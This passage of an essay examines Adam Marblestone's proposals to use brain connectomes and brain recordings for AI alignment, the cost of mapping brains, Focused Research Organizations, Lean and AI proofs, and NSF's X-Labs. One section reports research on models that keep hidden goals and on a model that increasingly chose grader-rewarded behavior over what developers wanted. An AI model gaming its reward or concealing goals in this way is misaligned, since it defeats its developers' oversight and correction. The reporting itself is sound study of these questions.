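- **Year 4:** add the three other species and hold a public hackathon in which alignment researchers look for steering circuits.
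- **Year 5:** complete the datasets, open the facility to outside users at cost, and plan medical and computing applications with other federal agencies.

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimeters, so the second year requires a fifty-fold increase in scale. The schedule has no date for the female mouse. It also covers only mapping, and others would have to turn a circuit into a reward function and try it on an AI.

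Another problem is that the maps would include only one animal from each species except the mouse. A wiring difference between one vole and two mice could have many causes, because the species differ in more than their mating habits and individual brains also vary. The maps would therefore be more useful for choosing which circuits to test than for showing what those circuits do.

### Tracing neurons with light

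Most connectomes are made with electron microscopes. Technicians cut tissue into extremely thin slices and image each one, and software stacks the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. Cell membranes scatter electrons strongly, so the outlines of cells stand out, but most of the molecules inside do not. The software often splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. In one block of mouse visual cortex, correcting about 1,500 neurons took years and more than a million manual edits. A lost or damaged slice can break the map into separate pieces.

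Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe a way to reduce both problems by giving neurons distinguishable labels. It works as follows:

1. Researchers inject a mixture of harmless viruses into a mouse's brain. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 proteins that spread throughout a cell.
2. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so the neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. There are $2^{18}-1=262{,}143$ possible combinations.
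3. The team embeds the tissue in a gel and swells it to five times its original width, which lets an ordinary light microscope pick out individual synapses.
4. Antibodies stain a few proteins at a time. The team photographs them, washes the antibodies out and repeats the process seven times, covering the 18 barcode proteins and five proteins found at synapses.
5. Software traces neurons by their shape and barcode together, and rejoins nearby fragments whose barcodes match, even across a gap.

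The repeated washing is possible because light does not damage the tissue. The result is a map that Marblestone calls a "molecularly annotated connectome", which records the types of cells and synapses as well as the wiring. The map still does not directly measure the strength of each synapse.

In a pilot study of the mouse hippocampus, barcodes let the software trace a neuron eight times as far before making an error. The comparison was with gray light-microscope images of the same labeled neurons, so it does not show that PRISM beats electron microscopy. The barcodes did not improve tracing of neurons that made no barcode proteins. Payne and colleagues plan to combine PRISM with stains that show the structure of all the surrounding tissue. A separate method, LICONN, already uses light microscopes to map every neuron in a block of mouse brain, according to Google Research's *A new light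 on neural connections*.

The pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimeter, and a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Mapping a whole brain would also require more barcodes. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so with 18 proteins more than 250 neurons would share each barcode on average. Doubling the number of proteins to 36 would give about 69 billion combinations, far more than the number of neurons.

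### What researchers had mapped by late 2026

The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Mapping a mouse brain at the same rate per neuron would take more than 18,000 years of labor, and probably longer because mouse neurons are larger.

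The fly is also the best evidence that comparing brains can locate the circuits behind social behavior. Males and females share most of their sensory and motor neurons. Just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are specific to males or differ between the sexes, but they make so many connections that 12% of his brain neurons are wired differently from the female's. The differing cells cluster in regions that control decisions. However, this comparison was between two sexes of one species, and many of the differing cells use genes already known to determine sex. Researchers comparing a vole with a mole-rat will not have such genes to guide them.

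The landmark map for mammals, which Princeton University (2025) announced in April 2025, covers a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex with more than half a billion connections. Researchers also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. Google, Harvard, Princeton and others are now mapping the mouse hippocampus, which makes up 2–3% of the brain, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Both regions belong to the learning subsystem and are sensible places to study memory and perception, but neither project covers the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Marblestone expects to find the social drives.

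Some projects in the field aim to map less than a whole mammal brain. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the female fly brain mapped in 2024, is leading a $19 million effort to make smaller comparative maps for researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

### From a mouse to a human

Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, used estimates from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to break down the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Imaging the brain with electron microscopes would cost about $300 million, and correcting the software's mistakes would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Because correction would cost so much more than imaging, E11 Bio started with barcodes rather than faster microscopes.

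Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio and others hope to lower the price of a mouse connectome to between $10 million and $30 million. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so mapping one at the same price per unit of tissue would cost between $10 billion and $30 billion. Forrest Collman, who worked on the map of mouse visual cortex, told The New York Times (2025) that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

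Marblestone doubts that anyone needs to map every neuron in a human brain. He would map whole mouse brains, the brains of several other mammals, and only the steering subsystem in humans. The steering subsystem is less than a tenth of the human brain, so at the same rate, mapping it should cost less than $1 billion to $3 billion. That roughly fits his estimate of hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars for the whole effort.

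The mouse figures are targets, however, and they assume that E11 Bio solves the remaining problems, including storage. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they came off the microscope. Marblestone hopes costs will fall as they did for DNA sequencing. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, and new methods then cut the price about a million-fold in ten years. But no one has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain.

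### What wiring can reveal about learning

Patel doubted that even a perfect map would explain the brain. He said researchers can inspect every weight in a language model but still cannot explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that researchers can describe the model's architecture, learning rule and training data. Patel pointed out that they know these things because they built the model, and that a connectome is more like the list of weights.

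Marblestone partly accepted this. He said a connectome "kind of just doesn't" reveal the learning algorithm to someone who starts with no theory and just simulates the wiring. But a researcher who already has several candidate algorithms can use what he called "a huge number of additional constraints" from the connectome to rule some out. It could show, for instance, how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the frontal cortex connects to hearing the same way it connects to vision. Answering such questions one experiment at a time takes far longer.

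The songbird study by Kornfeld and colleagues is a good example of what Marblestone means, because the wiring they mapped fit one proposed learning method. But a wiring map can help choose between proposed methods only when they predict different wiring. A map of dead tissue could not have replaced the MIT experiment that found tailored teaching signals in mice, because the group had to observe neurons during learning.

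His reply is more convincing for the steering subsystem than for the cortex. If genes fix most of the steering subsystem's connections, its rules should be visible in its wiring, whereas what the cortex has learned is stored in the strengths of its synapses. But many cells in the hypothalamus also communicate through chemicals that drift beyond the synapse, and a wiring diagram misses these signals unless researchers also map the receptors. Biologists have had the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, yet Marblestone still lists simulating a worm among the things neuroscience should try.

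### Training AI on brain recordings

Marblestone's second idea does not require anyone to understand the brain's circuits. An image classifier normally learns from labels such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers could also train it to predict the brain activity of a person or animal looking at the same picture. He thinks he first saw this in a blog post by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The network would minimize a cost function with two terms:

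$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}\big(\hat{y}_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{brain}}\big(\hat{b}_\theta(x),\,b(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its label and $b(x)$ the recorded brain activity. The network's predictions are $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{b}$, its weights are $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the brain term counts. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training. Because the network makes both predictions from the same inner layers, the brain term pushes those layers to represent pictures somewhat as the brain does.

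Brain recordings are attractive because they contain much more information than labels. A choice among 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits, while a recording of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers, though many will be noise. Marblestone suggests that the extra detail could help a network generalize and resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it.

Early tests support part of this. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network to both classify images and predict neural recordings from monkeys. It classified distorted images more accurately, although it had seen no distortions in training. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the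 models improved on tasks that depend on meaning.

These tests concern perception and language, so they provide little evidence about motives. For alignment, engineers would probably want recordings from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deep in the brain, during social interaction. A network could learn to predict compassion without becoming compassionate, as a con artist can, so engineers would also have to make the AI's rewards depend on the prediction, as the steering subsystem bases rewards on a Thought Assessor's output.

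The shortage of data is a more immediate obstacle. Marblestone said developers would already be training AI this way "if every iPhone was also a brain scanner." Andreas Tolias and others are building networks that imitate recorded brain activity, and these networks could supply some artificial recordings.

### What current training does to a model's drives

Marblestone and Payne argue that new methods are urgent because current ones train only a model's outward behavior. They write that training a model this way "seems to leave its internal drives and hidden goals untouched". They compare such a model to a sociopath who passes as cooperative.

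Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is too strong. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different task. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. Training on cases much like the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. This result is close to what Marblestone and Payne feared. The others are hard to explain if training never changes anything deeper than specific behaviors, though a test of behavior cannot rule out a hidden goal.

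In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. Reinforcement learning had apparently changed the model's goals in a way nobody wanted.

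So current training does seem to affect a model's drives, but developers cannot yet control the effect reliably and still need better reward design. This lack of control is also a problem for the brain-based approach, because an AI with a carefully designed steering subsystem might learn to satisfy that subsystem's criteria instead of caring about people. The methods that worked for Kutasov and colleagues needed no brain map, so a map would have to offer something that cheaper training cannot.

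### Ten years, or two

In December 2025 Marblestone told Patel that his timeline for transformative AI was "more in the 10-year-ish range", based partly on other people's forecasts and partly on intuition. Language models seemed to him "weirdly different" from the brain, and he would have been more confident if model-based reinforcement learning had produced the same abilities. He also said that he had not really worked on AI since language models took off.

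He admitted that brain mapping would not be very relevant in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people, though he said a connectome might "slightly" change a few things. If the five-year program began in January 2027, it would finish its first mouse at the end of 2028 and its last datasets at the end of 2031. On his ten-year timeline, that would leave about four years to find the relevant circuits, turn them into reward functions and test them on AI.

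Progress in 2026 makes his longer timeline harder to defend. When he spoke to Patel, he did not know whether machines would prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. These advances have not yet brought the single transformative event Marblestone had in mind, but they came without the return to brain-like designs he was waiting for.

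Faster AI progress could also speed up the mapping, since most of the cost of a connectome comes from correcting the errors software makes when tracing neurons. But researchers would still have to stain and image 500 cubic millimeters of tissue for every mouse.

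## Focused Research Organizations and the gaps they are meant to fill

E11 Bio needs biologists, chemists and programmers to work together for years on one system and then share it with other laboratories. Marblestone helped invent the Focused Research Organization (FRO) for projects like this. According to MIT, the idea grew out of conversations among researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory, most of whom were trying to map the brain. They later found similar needs in climate science, chemistry and other fields.

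### What makes an FRO different

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to set up 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant, and would produce one well-defined tool, dataset or process. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2022), a comment in *Nature*, suggested a wider range of $20–100 million over about five years, with milestones set in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in measurement resolution. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick co-founded Convergent Research in 2021, and looked for first projects with budgets of $20–50 million, teams of 10–30 people and terms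 of three to seven years.

Like a start-up, an FRO has full-time leaders and a close team, but it is funded to produce a public tool rather than a profit for investors. A university laboratory also serves the public, but it trains students, and its members advance by publishing under their own names. Unlike a national laboratory, which is a lasting institution with many missions, an FRO has one mission and then closes or hands over its work. An ARPA program, named after research agencies such as the US military's DARPA, can cost about as much as an FRO, but its manager pays separate universities and companies to do the research instead of employing a core team.

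Rodriques and Marblestone argue that the usual incentives leave a gap between companies and universities. Companies build teams but avoid tools they cannot charge for, while universities produce public knowledge but reward individuals more than teams. Some tools therefore need an engineering team funded by philanthropy or government. They add that a fixed term and budget will usually be enough, and that the team should be a temporary organization with its own chief executive.

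### Who else would build the tool?

Cultivarium, one of Convergent's FROs, illustrates the claim about incentives. Biologists can grow and engineer only a small number of microbes, and Cultivarium publishes methods for working with others. In *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, Marblestone explains why these methods were missing. An academic who cannot yet alter an organism must wait a long time for the first good paper and the next grant. A company that needs a product within a few years will choose an organism it already understands.

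The chemist Corin Wagen thinks people give up too quickly on companies as a way to do research. Wagen (2023), in *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations*, jokingly presented the start-up as a new kind of institution that would raise about $10 million from investors, hire experienced staff and pursue research with a realistic chance of profit. He argued that most research today is applied enough for someone to sell the results, and that paying customers are a better test of usefulness than publications. He also accepted that FROs would probably work for problems of the right size, and wanted start-ups to complement them.

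Marblestone disagrees with little of this. He told Patel that ambitious start-ups and FROs lie on a continuum, but warned that a company promising to "upload the brain" might never produce the mouse connectome that science needs. Wagen's argument is strongest for tools that individual customers would pay for. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that is making protein analysis cheaper, already works with contract research companies. Wagen's argument is weaker for tools that become more useful the more freely people share them.

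Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science* supports the claim about teams. Government grants of this size often go to centers that link 20 or more professors, each with money for about one student or postdoctoral researcher. Such a center suits open-ended discovery, but it has no single team to build an instrument, and university pay scales make it hard to keep chip designers or machine-learning engineers. A project like E11 Bio's barcoding method would suffer there, because its viruses, stains, microscopes and software all have to work together.

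But other institutions sometimes carry out projects of this size. The Allen Institute, for instance, made its mouse brain atlas with about $55 million of philanthropic money. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* (2025), Marblestone advises founders that if an existing institution could do the work with more money, the project probably isn't an FRO. The rule is sensible, but funders will often have to guess what an existing institution could do.

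The claim about temporary, founder-led organizations needs the most qualification. Marblestone and Gamick write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that some founders struggle to make important decisions quickly, release imperfect work or manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. It also sits on the FROs' boards, deals with funders and helps to reorganize leadership teams. The temporary organizations therefore depend a good deal on Convergent, their parent organization, which has no closing date.

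### Lean, and who looks after it

Marblestone started from biology and did not expect mathematicians to need more than whiteboards. Convergent's survey of the field led it to Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical proofs. Microsoft and others had developed Lean for years. Lean became an FRO in July 2023, with a five-year mission to make the language easier to use, automate more of proving and support proofs of a million lines, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*.

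A mathematician using Lean writes the assumptions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks whether the conclusion follows. Readers still have to check that the theorem means what its author intended, but they no longer have to trust the author's reasoning. Marblestone's example is an amateur who wants to add to a proof by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Tao would have little reason to believe a stranger's result, but he could believe it if it passed Lean's check.

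Lean will still need bug fixes and new features after the five-year term ends in July 2028. Renaissance Philanthropy notes that university researchers often lack the incentive, talent and money to maintain high-quality software, so Lean cannot simply return to a university. Rodriques and Marblestone anticipated part of this problem in 2020. They would renew an FRO only in exceptional cases, but they expected some FROs to lead to lasting facilities that would maintain their tools. Convergent now asks each team to plan early for a permanent home, which could be a foundation, a government body or a company.

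The stated aim for Lean is "long-term self-sustainability". The AI companies that use Lean could pay for it, but each would benefit even if only its rivals paid, which is the same public-goods problem that justified the FRO. A fixed term can suit a push to improve a language, but the language itself still needs support after the term ends. Lean will be a test of whether Convergent can find permanent support for a free tool.

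### What he expected AI to prove

Lean also gives AI a clear training signal. A model proposes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs. In December 2025 Marblestone told Patel that this method would "just keep working", and compared it to how AlphaGo learned to search for moves in Go. He pointed to DeepMind's AlphaProof and Harmonic, a start-up valued at more than $1 billion.

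Marblestone was right about the direction of progress but, like most people, unsure about its speed. He had not felt able to predict an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came eleven months later, along with solutions to many other open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

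Lean played a substantial part in this, but AI did not always need it. Anthropic's four papers of November 2026 on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, came with proofs checked in Lean, The Record reported in December. In October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% included proof code that a computer could check. The rest had no such code, so the model could evidently also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. Proof checkers are designed to catch such errors. Other major AI proofs of 2026 also have computer-checked versions, but Lean is only one of several languages for writing them.

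Marblestone treated the choice of what to prove as a separate problem. He suggested that a good theorem compresses mathematics, because it is short and makes many other proofs shorter. One way to write this down is to let $\ell(p\mid K)$ be the length of the shortest proof of theorem $p$ that uses a body of known results $K$. The value of a new theorem $T$ is then

$$V(T)=\sum_i\big[\ell(p_i\mid K)-\ell(p_i\mid K\cup\{T\})\big]-\ell(T\mid K)$$

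If a theorem $T$ takes 200 lines to prove and shortens 50 other proofs by 30 lines each, its value is 1,500 − 200 = 1,300 lines. An AI could use this score as a reward for making conjectures. But it could inflate the score by counting thousands of trivial consequences, so somebody would have to decide which theorems matter, which is much of the judgment the score was meant to replace.

The famous problems that AI solved in 2026 are weak evidence about this part of the forecast, because people had posed them. Twenty-five Fields medalists made a similar distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

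### Proofs about software

Marblestone expects the same tools to make software more secure. A programmer can test a program on a thousand inputs and miss the one that a hacker will use, while a proof can cover every input. A proof could show, for example, that nothing in the part of memory open to users can affect another part. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. DARPA has backed a small helicopter with provably secure software, but such projects have been rare because the proofs took so much skilled labor, which AI could supply.

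That leaves the specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. If a programmer requires only that a sorting function's output be in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, and Lean would accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Marblestone gives a harder example, code that helps run a power grid. The grid's engineers may know the system well without knowing how to state its security properties formally. In December 2025 Convergent was incubating a possible FRO on this problem.

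Old software is especially difficult. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* notes that much of what a popular program should do is recorded only in emails, bug reports and other informal records. An AI could write a replacement and prove it correct in Lean, but it could still break anything that relied on behavior the proof didn't cover. Memory errors are an easier target because much the same safety property applies to many programs. Companies already sell this kind of work. Runtime Verification, for example, turns software written in Rust into Lean proofs of correctness.

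### The price of closing every gap

Convergent looks for new FROs by asking scientists what is holding back their fields. Some describe a graduate student's next experiment, but others describe missing equipment or data, which Marblestone compares to a miniature Hubble Space Telescope. Putting Hubble into orbit helped every astronomer, although the launch was not itself a discovery. Convergent lists such missing capabilities in its Gap Map. Marblestone and Gamick give priority to those that could support many later inventions, as cheap DNA sequencing has done.

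Marblestone told Patel that the map's size surprised him most. It lists a few hundred capabilities, and he said that if each took a project the size of a technology start-up, building them all would cost "only a few billion dollars". Convergent's own figures suggest a higher total, since 300 FROs at $20–100 million each would cost $6–30 billion. A $3 billion budget would give each FRO $10 million, half the minimum in the 2022 proposal.

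Actual funding supports the same conclusion. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. At that rate, about $36 million each, 300 FROs would cost about $11 billion. Marblestone's figure fits better with a smaller estimate in the field notes of 100 to 200 gaps suited to FROs, which would cost $2–10 billion at $20–50 million each.

None of these totals includes the cost of failed projects, upkeep or using the finished tools, such as the brain mapping that would follow E11 Bio's work. Marblestone also says that the Gap Map is "not really comprehensive" and mainly summarizes conversations, so more conversations would probably reveal more gaps. Governments could still afford $30 billion over a decade or two, so his broader point holds after the correction.

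### What the first FROs have delivered

Convergent has launched ten FROs in the United States, in fields from astrophysics to immunology, and two in Britain. The main results Marblestone listed for FAS in December 2025 included the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body and a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon if people made it more alkaline. FROs had also put new brain interfaces into human studies and built the software behind the new industry of AI for mathematics.

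This list comes from Convergent's leaders, and some of the results are hard to judge from their summaries. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, by a factor of 27. In the field notes, he and Gamick describe methods that let researchers run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. Running more samples at once should lower the cost, but not necessarily by the same factor. Rodriques had given a 100-fold drop in the cost of proteomics as an example of what an FRO should aim for.

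Lean offers stronger evidence because mathematicians and AI companies outside Convergent chose to build on it. But Lean was a working language before 2023, and its users might have improved it without an FRO. To measure what the FRO added, an evaluator would have to compare Lean's progress with the progress it would likely have made without one.

Marblestone and Gamick acknowledge management mistakes, though they do not name a project that missed its goal. They first copied DARPA's fixed numerical milestones and found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Start-up measures, such as revenue or user numbers, did not suit early research either. FROs now keep one long-term goal, revise their near-term plans several times a year, and set points for deciding whether to continue. This makes sense for research, but it loosens the predefined milestones in the original idea. Outsiders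 will also find it harder to tell a wise change of plan from a failure.

Funding has also been difficult, since a team that runs short of money halfway through has to stop and look for donors. Recruitment went better than skeptics expected, although large technology companies can still outbid FROs for some specialists.

Few FROs have finished their terms. By December 2025 a small number had become new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon. Many research organizations outside universities are too new to have clear results, according to the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*. Rodriques told FAS that the FRO model was "still an experiment". He has also relaxed its rules, and now thinks a mission may take three years or seven, or may need several projects instead of one.

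### Governments take up the idea

Britain has funded FROs directly. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) worked with Convergent on an open call that drew nearly 100 applications. Five teams took part in a six-month residency, and Convergent Research (2026) announced that two became FROs in April 2026. Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to build tools for measuring and forecasting the condition of ecosystems. Meridial received £14 million for a microscope system that will track synapses in living animals over time. If it works, it will record how connections change as an animal learns, which a connectome of dead tissue cannot show. A separate British program supports Bind Research, which studies proteins without a fixed shape to make them easier to target with drugs.

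The largest commitment comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which in December 2025 announced a program called Tech Labs, with up to $1 billion for independent research teams. By May 2026 NSF had renamed it X-Labs and raised the sum to $1.5 billion over ten years. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress had already used the name "X-Labs" in a proposal for 25 federally funded labs, each receiving $10–50 million a year for seven years, according to AIP.

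Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, describes the initiative's funding stages. Selected teams get up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Those that pass a review get $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and a second review can lead to another round on the same terms. A team that passed every stage could therefore receive $40–300 million for four to six years of work, and five teams at the top of that range would use the entire $1.5 billion budget.

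X-Labs resemble FROs in their full-time teams, independence and milestones, but NSF's purpose is more commercial. It wants teams to go beyond "publications and datasets" and produce platforms ready for private investment. An NSF official described the goal as bridging the "valley of death" between a laboratory prototype and a successful product, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*. Marblestone and Gamick explicitly distinguish FROs from such efforts, and datasets are among FROs' main products. Rodriques had urged NSF to support work that is "deeply pre-commercial" or open source, because the private sector does the least of it. A program that selects for commercial promise might fund a better sensor but reject a project like Lean.

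Rock-Torcivia also criticizes NSF for asking for proposals before it had settled basic rules. Less than a month before one deadline, the agency had not written the criteria for choosing which teams would advance past planning, and an official could not say how much of a budget could go toward building a laboratory. NSF planned to start the first planning grants in December 2026, but early that month it was still inviting proposals on some topics and had not listed any winners on the program's page.
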